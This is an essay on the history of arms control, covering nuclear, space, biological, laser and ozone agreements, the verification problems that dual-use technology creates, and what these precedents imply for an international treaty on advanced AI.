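The NPT was a response to a forecast that nuclear weapons would spread. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. A secret study by his defence secretary had named eight states that could build them within ten years, including Sweden, Australia and Japan. China's test in 1964 made the forecast more believable, but the spread of nuclear weapons hadn't yet killed anyone.

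Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons suited both superpowers. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep West Germany from getting them, and it objected to an American plan for a NATO fleet whose members would share control of nuclear missiles. Once Washington dropped the plan, the two governments could work together on a treaty, which they opened for signature in July 1968.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets unequal terms. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone else and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy and can expect help in developing it.

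Under the basic safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA. Inspectors then check the accounts, take measurements and install seals and cameras. They aim to notice quickly if enough material for a bomb goes missing, which for plutonium the agency puts at about 8 kilograms. The system is weak because it depends on an honest declaration. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had run a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Robichaud counts 140 states that have accepted it, but states can still decline it.

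Some of the most valuable terms aren't in the treaty. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union stopped its Warsaw Pact allies from pursuing them. For West Germany or Japan, an American guarantee was a more immediate reason not to build nuclear weapons than the promise of disarmament.

At first the treaty was, in Robichaud's words, "more signal than barrier". France and China stayed out until 1992, and several states with weapons programmes, including India, Israel and South Africa, didn't join either. Its initial term was 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. Members tightened the rules mostly after alarms. India's test in 1974 prompted the main exporters to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme led to the Additional Protocol. Although India's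 test destroyed no city and Iraq never finished a bomb, both cases alarmed governments because they showed that the existing rules could fail.

### Why most states that could have built the bomb did not

About a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s on, beginning with Sweden, Canada and Australia, and most of them gave up. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that every country able to build an atomic bomb had done so, which soon stopped being true. Today only nine countries have nuclear weapons. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in exchange for economic help and security assurances.

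The usual reasons governments forgo nuclear weapons fit a deterrence calculation fairly well, and none requires a government to fear the bomb itself. An alliance with a nuclear power makes a bomb less valuable, because the ally already has protection. Export controls make a bomb harder and more expensive to build, and a government that tries anyway risks sanctions or an attack like those Israel made on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Help with civilian nuclear programs makes refraining more attractive.

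A government also needs some confidence that its neighbours will not build nuclear weapons. In 1967 Latin American countries agreed to make their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, the first in an inhabited part of the world, which gave them a way to reassure each other before an arms race began. An identifiable adversary often makes a government more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Pakistan pursued the bomb because it feared India and did not trust any ally to protect it.

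Most governments have come to see nuclear weapons as something a respectable country doesn't need, and Robichaud thinks this norm may matter more than guarantees, controls or pressure. He links it to the taboo against using the weapons, which grew as people learned what had happened in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If he is right, the harm done in those cities did a lot to discourage governments from acquiring nuclear weapons, but slowly and indirectly.

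### SALT I and parity

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, seven years after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and no new disaster had prompted them. They might have started a year earlier, but the United States called them off when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia.

The military balance had changed more than the danger. In 1964 the Soviet Union had rejected an American proposal to freeze missile numbers, which would have left it far behind. By about 1970 it had as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States, so a freeze would no longer keep it behind. Satellites let each side count the other's launchers without sending inspectors. Missile defences were likely to be very expensive, and in 1969 the US Senate came within one vote of stopping the American system. The Soviet Union had fought border clashes with China that year and had reason to want calmer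 relations with Washington, especially once President Nixon began seeking closer ties with Beijing.

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement. The Interim Agreement froze land-based launchers at roughly 1,050 for the United States and 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and capped those on submarines. It didn't limit bombers or the number of warheads per missile. Both sides were learning to put several warheads on one missile, and they added thousands over the rest of the decade. The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* acknowledges that the SALT treaties did not fully succeed in cutting arsenals, but says they prepared the way for later treaties that did more.

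Nuclear parity made possible a bargain that nobody could find in 1946. When only one side has the weapon, it is very hard to order the steps of an agreement so that neither side is exposed along the way. The United States and China may be better placed to negotiate over AI than Truman and Stalin were over the bomb, if Scher and his co-authors are right that the leading Chinese company is only about six months behind. But the comparison fails if even a short lead in AI proves decisive, because six months would then be a far greater advantage than a few hundred extra missiles.

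### How much did fear contribute?

Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. She points out that governments took more than a decade after the war to create their first international nuclear authority, and that they had other purposes for it. They chose safeguards that enough states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

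There is still a good case that fear made leaders willing to negotiate at all. Bohr's argument failed in 1944, but a year and a half later American policy was close to it. Zaidi and Dafoe think a spectacularly disruptive technology can make governments consider ideas that would normally look naive. The atomic proposals of 1946 were more intrusive than anything the United Nations Charter required, and governments discussed no such scheme for any other weapon in the 1940s. The main ideas of the test ban had been under discussion for years before the Cuban missile crisis, which gave Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a strong reason to settle for the part they could agree on.

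Neither comparison isolates the effect of fear. In 1944 the bomb was also secret, so Bohr had no public support. Zaidi and Dafoe credit the reception of the 1946 proposals partly to fear of atomic war, but also to the recent experience of a terrible war, the founding of new international institutions and the prestige of the scientists who campaigned for control. They add that much of the support was shallow. Baruch and his team backed international control only as long as it required no substantial compromises from the United States.

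Fear seems to have been the main reason leaders began negotiating. The treaties they signed depended much more on what each government wanted and could verify than on fear.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The danger is still visible, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons has expired. New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Putin had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

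According to *After New START* (2026), the two countries have no legally binding limits on their strategic forces for the first time since the early 1970s. There were earlier gaps too. The 1972 freeze on launchers lapsed in 1977, and its successor, SALT II, never entered into force, but both governments kept roughly to the agreed numbers for years. So informal restraint can last, though either side can abandon it at any time.

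Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. American officials also want it to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons, which New START left out. China refuses to join disarmament talks for now and says the countries with the largest arsenals must cut first. Its position resembles the Soviet Union's in 1964. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks with Washington should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

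The NPT remains in force, but its members are finding it harder to agree. In May 2026 their review conference ended without a joint document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the failure largely to a dispute over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards. The five recognised nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

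On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. In a joint statement, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (full text in Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985, two years before they signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they set no date for it and announced no negotiations on arms limits. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day Trump cast doubt on whether the United States would reduce its arsenal (Abdalla, *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision*, 2026).

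### Was demonstrated harm necessary or sufficient?

Visible danger clearly wasn't sufficient to produce the treaties. Everyone at the negotiating table in 1946 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and so did everyone in Shenzhen in 2026. Because that knowledge has hardly changed since 1945, it can't explain why governments reached agreements in 1963, 1968 and 1972 but not in 1946 or 2026. Changes in the military balance, the means of checking compliance and relations between the great powers explain the timing better.

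It is harder to say whether harm was necessary, because every nuclear treaty came after Hiroshima. Perhaps no government would have accepted inspectors or given up a weapons programme if the bomb had existed only on paper. The NPT is some evidence against this, since its members acted on a forecast of how the bomb would spread, but they already knew what the bomb could do. Only cases outside nuclear weapons can show whether states will limit something before it has hurt anyone.

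## Have states accepted binding limits before harm was seen?

Governments have accepted such limits several times, with mixed results. At The Hague in 1899 they promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, a weapon no army had yet used on a large scale. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which were not projectiles, and soon both sides were firing gas shells as well. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists poison gas, submarines and air-delivered weapons as cases in which states genuinely wanted restraint but couldn't maintain it in wartime. Later treaties have a better record.

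### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. No state had yet done so. But people knew something about nuclear explosions in space, because in July 1962 the United States had set off a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, writes that it damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. The 1963 test ban covered such explosions, four years before the Outer Space Treaty banned orbital weapons that were still only designs.

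Buono (2025) recounts in *The Province of All Mankind* that some American officers thought orbital bombs were promising because they expected a warhead in orbit to reach its target within minutes and to be hard for an enemy to find. Thomas Schelling thought the bombs might even strengthen deterrence and blamed the public outcry against them on "intellectual laziness". The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that a ban without inspections would let the Soviet Union develop the weapon secretly while the United States did nothing. But deputy defence secretary Roswell Gilpatric said in September 1962 that putting bombs in orbit was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future. Ordinary missiles did the same job more cheaply and accurately. The United States also wanted the Soviet Union to stop objecting to spy satellites. It did so in 1963, which Buono considers the biggest prize.

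Inspection was the main obstacle, as it had been in the test ban talks. A committee of American officials unanimously advised President Kennedy against a ban, partly because foreign inspectors might learn about the secret spy satellites. Kennedy asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection for everything. In September 1963 an American official told a Soviet diplomat privately that it would not, and the Soviet foreign minister soon offered a ban in public. The two governments made the promise in a non-binding UN resolution that October and turned it into a treaty four years later.

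The Joint Chiefs objected again in 1966 that the United States couldn't tell whether a satellite was carrying a bomb. The government replied, in a memo quoted in The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, that one bomb would not upset the strategic balance, and that a force large enough to matter would involve too many satellites and too much supporting activity to hide. American intelligence had already estimated, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (1963), that it would see Soviet tests of an orbital weapon at least a year or two before the weapon was accurate and reliable. The United States could therefore tolerate missing a small violation, because it would catch a large one in time to respond. This reasoning fails for any technology where a single hidden example could be decisive.

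Soviet compliance with the treaty was soon in question. In November 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, announced that the Soviet Union had tested a missile that entered orbit and came down before completing a circuit. He argued that the test didn't violate the treaty because the missile carried no warhead and didn't finish an orbit, and because the treaty didn't prohibit developing such weapons. State Department officials disagreed, but the US government wanted Soviet help in finishing the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

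No country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since, though Russia may be about to. In November 2026 German media reported intelligence warnings that it could launch Sputnik-S, a satellite armed with a nuclear explosive, within 60 days. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, cautions that the reports leave out how likely the analysts thought this was. Russia denies the story, and Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, told Newsweek that he didn't think there was evidence for it (Cole, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, 2026). The treaty has no procedure for settling the matter. Russia could also veto any Security Council response, as it did in 2024 when the United States and Japan proposed a resolution that only reaffirmed the ban (Cotterell, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*, 2026). In December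 Russia also told the UN that it would stop reporting its military satellites (Gohd, *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*, 2026).

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further by banning the development and production of the weapons as well as their possession. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) calls it the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, and lists 187 parties. The treaty was only partly a response to harm. Japan had spread plague in China during the Second World War, but nobody had used the far more advanced weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union had developed since.

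Western governments thought they were giving up very little by banning biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that releases them. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) quotes British analysts who judged that biological weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". A ban would also discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons.

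The convention has no inspectors. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that governments thought verification was impossible and signed anyway, because a violation would not seriously threaten their security. The Soviet Union violated the convention almost at once. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow didn't admit to the programme until 1992, after a senior scientist had defected to Britain.

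Some of the programme's scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. An inspection system might have given them reason to doubt it. Members began exchanging yearly reports in 1987 and spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat while exposing the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

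### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s, several armies could build a portable laser that would permanently blind a soldier a kilometre or more away. China was offering one for export, and the US Army was close to producing another. In October 1995, after a campaign led by the Red Cross, governments adopted a protocol banning such lasers. The United States cancelled its laser the same month. The protocol is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons.

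Of these treaties, the protocol on blinding laser weapons is the clearest case of a ban made before any harm. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for barring a new technology. But the ban is narrow. States may not use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but the protocol doesn't forbid them to develop or stockpile such lasers. Armies kept the lasers they cared about, such as those that measure distances, guide bombs or temporarily dazzle an enemy, and the ban doesn't cover blindness that these cause incidentally. There are no inspections. No army is known to have used blinding lasers systematically since. A soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can usually shoot him instead, so it's hard to say how much of this is due to the protocol.

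### The Montreal Protocol

Unlike these weapons, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) made a lot of money. Companies used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronic circuits, because they don't burn and are barely toxic. By the 1980s, well over $100 billion worth of equipment in the United States alone depended on them.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs were so stable that they would drift up into the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, passes it on to a loose oxygen atom, and is then free to start again:

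Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s because of a prediction that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. Nobody had yet measured a loss. The forecasts then became less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 16% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982, and 2 to 4% in 1984. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts in CFCs.

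**The ozone hole.** Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station each October had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted it. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected air currents or the solar cycle. The cause was still unsettled when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. That same day, an American research plane flying from Chile took some of the clearest measurements linking the hole to chlorine, and scientists announced the results two weeks later.

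People who study the talks disagree about how much the ozone hole mattered. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that delegates deliberately set it aside because nobody could explain it, and bargained over forecasts of gradual worldwide ozone loss. The political scientist Karen Litfin doubts that they could ignore it. In *Ozone Discourses* she argues that the hole made caution more persuasive, even if it never appeared in the formal case for cuts. Her account seems more plausible, because governments had refused to agree to any cuts just before the discovery, even though forecasts had been improving for years. When the delegates did agree to cuts, they had seen an alarming change in the atmosphere, but Benedick is right that nobody had yet shown that CFCs caused it, let alone that it had given anyone cancer.

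Governments also started cautiously. The protocol froze consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level and then required a cut of half by 1998. Members could tighten these limits by vote as the science improved, without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990, once the cause was settled, they agreed to end production by 2000, and two years later richer countries moved their own deadline forward to 1996. Governments therefore accepted the first limits before there was proof, but agreed to a complete ban only once there was.

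Spray cans could use other gases, but in 1987 CFCs had no good replacement in most refrigerators or in electronics. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for one around 1980, when new regulation began to look unlikely. It said in 1986 that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if there was a market for them. The Montreal Protocol created that market, and companies were soon selling new refrigerants. Electronics manufacturers found that they could clean many circuits with citrus-based solvents or water, or skip the cleaning. American producers had begun supporting international limits in 1986, partly because they feared that the United States would otherwise restrict them alone and leave the business to European rivals. CFCs also made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales.

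The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used few CFCs an extra ten years to comply. China and India still refused to sign, since they were about to supply refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people and saw no reason to pay more to fix a problem rich countries had caused. In 1990 the richer members set up a fund to cover the added cost of switching. It began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. Both did within two years. The fund has since paid out several billion dollars.

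Members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them or buying their refrigerators and air conditioners. South Korea, which exported such goods, joined in 1992. Taiwan couldn't join but followed the rules. Every UN member now belongs to the treaty, and some economists regard these trade limits as the main reason.

The Montreal Protocol was an unusually good deal for the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, nearly all from deaths avoided over more than a century. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone. These estimates depend heavily on how one values lives far in the future, but they gave a sceptical Reagan administration a reason to lead whatever other countries did.

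Compliance was good, though not perfect. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States and Europe in the 1990s, and Russia missed its deadline and closed its factories only after other countries funded the closures. In 2018 scientists noticed that one CFC was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down. CFCs are easy to monitor because they escape into the air, which anyone with the right instruments can sample. The ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by the 2060s.

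### The pandemic agreement

COVID-19 did highly visible harm. It killed at least seven million people by official counts and probably more than twice as many. In 2021, during the pandemic, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began negotiating a treaty to prevent the next one or handle it better. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The United States, which was leaving the organisation, had dropped out of the talks.

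Under the agreement, countries are to strengthen their health systems, watch for diseases that pass from animals to people, and share medical supplies more fairly. Many of these duties apply only "as appropriate" or as national law allows. The agreement explicitly gives the WHO no power to order countries to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations, and it provides no inspectors or penalties. The most concrete promise was that participating drug companies would set aside a fifth of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments for the WHO to distribute, in exchange for quick access to samples of new pathogens. Governments couldn't agree on the details, so they left them to an annex, and the agreement couldn't open for signature without it.

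Governments agreed that the pandemic had been terrible, but they drew different lessons from it. Poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines, while countries with large drug industries wanted to protect patents. After two years of lockdowns, many people wanted less interference from international bodies. The ozone negotiators had a specific product to restrict, but the governments negotiating the pandemic treaty each had their own idea of what it was for.

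### Comparing the cases

The table sets the five agreements side by side.

| Agreement and result | Harm already seen | Value given up | Substitute available | Compliance checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty: no known breach of the orbital ban | Partly; a test had damaged satellites | Low | Yes, ordinary missiles | A large force, yes; one bomb, no |
| Biological Weapons Convention: Soviet Union broke it | Partly; Japanese attacks in China | Low for nuclear powers | Yes, nuclear weapons | No |
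| Blinding lasers protocol: no known systematic use | No | Low | Yes, other weapons | Use, to some extent; stockpiles, no |
| Montreal Protocol: kept and tightened | Partly; ozone hole seen, cause unproven | Moderate | For some uses in 1987, for most soon after | Yes, from trade records and air samples |
| Pandemic Agreement: adopted with weak duties | Yes | Low; governments refused costlier terms | None for vaccines | Barely |

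In these cases, the amount of earlier harm doesn't predict an agreement's success. The agreement that followed the worst harm has the weakest obligations, and the lasers protocol followed almost no harm. The availability of substitutes is a better predictor, since all four agreements with firm prohibitions covered something that states could replace. Agreement also seems easier when the thing being restricted has little value, although the Montreal Protocol shows that this isn't essential. Verification affects whether states keep a treaty more than whether they sign it. The Soviet Union built its largest secret programme under the convention that nobody could verify. The lasers protocol seems to have survived without inspections mainly because few armies wanted the weapon.

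Five hand-picked cases can't establish causation, and the table leaves out the treaties that governments discussed but never signed. Its value column is particularly suspect because a weapon that nobody built tends to look worthless afterwards, even though the Joint Chiefs, for example, didn't consider orbital bombs worthless in 1962.

If the pattern is real, it is discouraging for AI governance. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and judges AI harder to restrain on most of them. It notes that chemical and biological weapons had limited military value, and that leading in AI brings a country prestige, whereas leading in biological weapons brought stigma. These ratings are the author's judgement, but it is hard to think of one of these weapons that governments boasted about as they do about AI.

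### Three ways to control a powerful technology

Emery-Xu and colleagues know of no clear case in which great powers agreed to hold back a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They say this while comparing three arrangements that governments could design for advanced AI.

The first, called NPT+, combines non-proliferation with norms of use. A few leading countries keep the technology, agree on how to use it, prevent others from getting it, and give them access to its benefits in return. Great powers like this arrangement because it preserves their lead. It also needs less intrusive monitoring, since tracking goods across borders is easier than watching what a rival does at home. A single violation matters less too, because the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. But NPT+ doesn't stop the leading countries from racing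 one another. It is enough if the danger levels off, as it did once the United States and the Soviet Union had so many warheads that one more hardly mattered, but not if each advance in AI keeps bringing an advantage worth taking risks for.

Verified restrictions would bind the leaders too. Governments could enforce caps on one another, or give an international body the power to approve large training runs. Monitors would have to catch violations early enough for other countries to stop them, and each country would want to know that it would be no worse off if the scheme collapsed. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect restrictions to be easiest to agree on before any country has pulled far ahead, because a clear leader would want an enormous concession in return. They also say that a cap, by keeping competitors level, could leave several of them just short of a breakthrough and tempted to cheat.

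The third arrangement is an international monopoly, in which one organisation controls the most advanced AI, much as the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have controlled uranium. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a country's training run was permitted, because no country would have the hardware for one. If the organisation got far enough ahead, others might not try to compete. The danger is that a state, or the organisation itself, would use that power against everyone else.

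Emery-Xu and colleagues consider NPT+ the most feasible option because it has the strongest precedent, but they think it is too early to say which option would work best. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others want treaties that impose verified restrictions, so the claim about precedent counts most heavily against their proposals.

### Is there really no precedent?

The paper's appendix lists about forty arms control treaties since 1868, and several are worth testing against the claim.

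The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans development, production and possession, and it subjects the United States, Russia and China to intrusive inspections. By 2023 its members had destroyed all 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. The convention shows that great powers will sometimes let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites. But gas had already killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and modern armies had better weapons, so this isn't a case of states accepting binding limits on a valuable technology before seeing harm.

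The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty comes closer. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy an entire class of accurate, modern missiles, stop producing them and admit each other's inspectors. Still, both kept bombers and longer-range missiles that could hit the same targets.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a better example of states accepting limits before harm was seen than Emery-Xu and colleagues allow. Its fifth article banned developing and testing missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, whereas they say the treaty limited only deployment. They are more convincing when they say that missile defences didn't work well at the time, and that the United States left the treaty once the technology looked more promising.

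The most serious challenge is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Battleships were the most powerful weapons of their day, and few admirals believed anything could replace them. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy nevertheless agreed to scrap or cancel dozens, to build almost no new ones for ten years, and to limit their size and guns. They needed no inspectors because a battleship is hard to hide. Japan had accepted three ships for every five that the United States and Britain each had, and it let the limits lapse at the end of 1936. While the limits held, the navies put much of their money into cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not restrict.

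The treaty seems to have limited a powerful technology for about fourteen years, even though that technology had no good replacement. A defender of the claim could call cruisers the substitute, but by that standard almost any weapon has one, and no case could count against the claim. The treaty set a cap, so every member still had a fleet, and the fleets stayed in a known proportion. A country that gives up a weapon needs a substitute mainly because a rival might keep it, so it needs one much less if each side can see that the other is keeping to the same limit. There is no recorded case of major powers halting the development of a technology they considered decisive, but in this case they agreed to stop building more of it while they could count each other's ships.

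## How does AI's dual use change the prospects for a treaty?

The countries that signed the 1922 naval treaty could count each other's battleships, which were easy to tell apart from cargo ships. AI is much harder to monitor because it is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. A single data centre may serve a bank, a drug company and an air force. To find out what a rival was doing there, a government might have to send in inspectors, who would also learn things that the rival had good reason to hide.

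Almost all technologies, including ships, are dual use to some extent, and states have still limited many of them. How hard a technology is to limit depends on how its civilian and military uses overlap.

### Why governments refuse inspections

Rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though arming is expensive. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. A government could prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect whatever it likes, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments refuse because of what else the rival would see. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

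For an agreement to work, monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating while leaving the monitored state secure. It can't reveal so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

A simplified version of their formal model shows how these requirements can collide. Suppose that a secret weapons programme costs *k* a year and has a probability *q* of succeeding in any year, and that success would be worth *G* more than being caught. If the programme doesn't succeed that year, inspectors detect it with probability *d*. Success or detection ends the agreement, and the cheat loses benefits worth *S*. Ignoring the discounting of future gains, the government complies if

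[*q* + *d*(1 − *q*)]*S* ≥ *qG* − *k*

If *q* is 10%, *G* is 100, *k* is 1 and *S* is 20, inspectors need at least a 39% chance of detecting the programme each year. If *G* is 200, they need 94%. Suppose that inspections with more than a 60% chance of detection would expose too many military secrets. An agreement is then possible if the prize, *G*, is 100 but not if it is 200.

Superintelligence could be an enormous prize, so a treaty limiting it would need very good monitoring. But the model also has an encouraging result. If inspections gave away no secrets, some agreement would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat. A cheat whose rival always found out immediately would gain nothing over an open arms race, because the rival would respond just as it would have without a treaty. (This assumes that the rival could still respond as quickly, which might not be true if it had shut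 down its data centres.)

Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can go. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to look for weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was then trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, participants discuss whether admitting inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. If China or the United States turned inspectors away from a data centre, the other might make the same mistake.

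Negotiators can sometimes limit how much inspections reveal. In the early 1980s, during the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. In the second round, which led to the 1987 treaty, it proposed access to a single production plant and devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

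### Distinguishability and integration

Some technologies make this trade-off much worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the variation with two properties.

*Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian manufacturers make it the same way, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable pattern, and how quickly someone could convert it. Inspectors have to look more closely at technologies that are less distinguishable.

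*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Technologies become more integrated when they can do many jobs and each additional use costs little. Inspections of more integrated technologies reveal more. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks, but an inspector at a drone factory may learn about many kinds of military and commercial drone.

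Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Some changed so much over time that they count more than once, which gives 29 episodes. Using historical records, they rated each episode high or low on both properties.

| Combination | Prediction for arms control | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, narrow use | Best prospects; little need for inspection and little to lose from it | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early space technology |
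| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | Modest prospects; intrusive inspections of a small range of activities | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| Distinguishable, wide use | Modest prospects; states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspectors' access | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | Worst prospects, a "dead zone" | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953 |

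The results broadly fit the theory. Both episodes in the most favourable group produced agreements. In the dead zone, which also includes motor vehicles and space technology since 1970, the only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe consider flawed because nobody could verify it. The nuclear and chemical treaties relied on inspections, as the theory predicts for technologies with narrow uses, but states never agreed to limit early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles. States reached agreements on eight of the widely used but recognisable technologies without any inspections. Where they allowed inspectors, they restricted them. The Korean armistice, for instance, let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

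This pattern is useful, but five episodes are a small basis for forecasting failure. The authors assigned the ratings themselves, and a rating of only high or low leaves out a lot of detail. Governments may also have had other reasons not to limit a technology. Motor vehicles, for example, were so useful that states might have refused to limit them even if inspectors could have seen everything. Vaynman and Volpe describe the effect of technology with other factors held equal, and Vaynman has since written about one of those factors. Her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), according to New Books Network's summary, argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible.

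### Missiles that looked like space rockets

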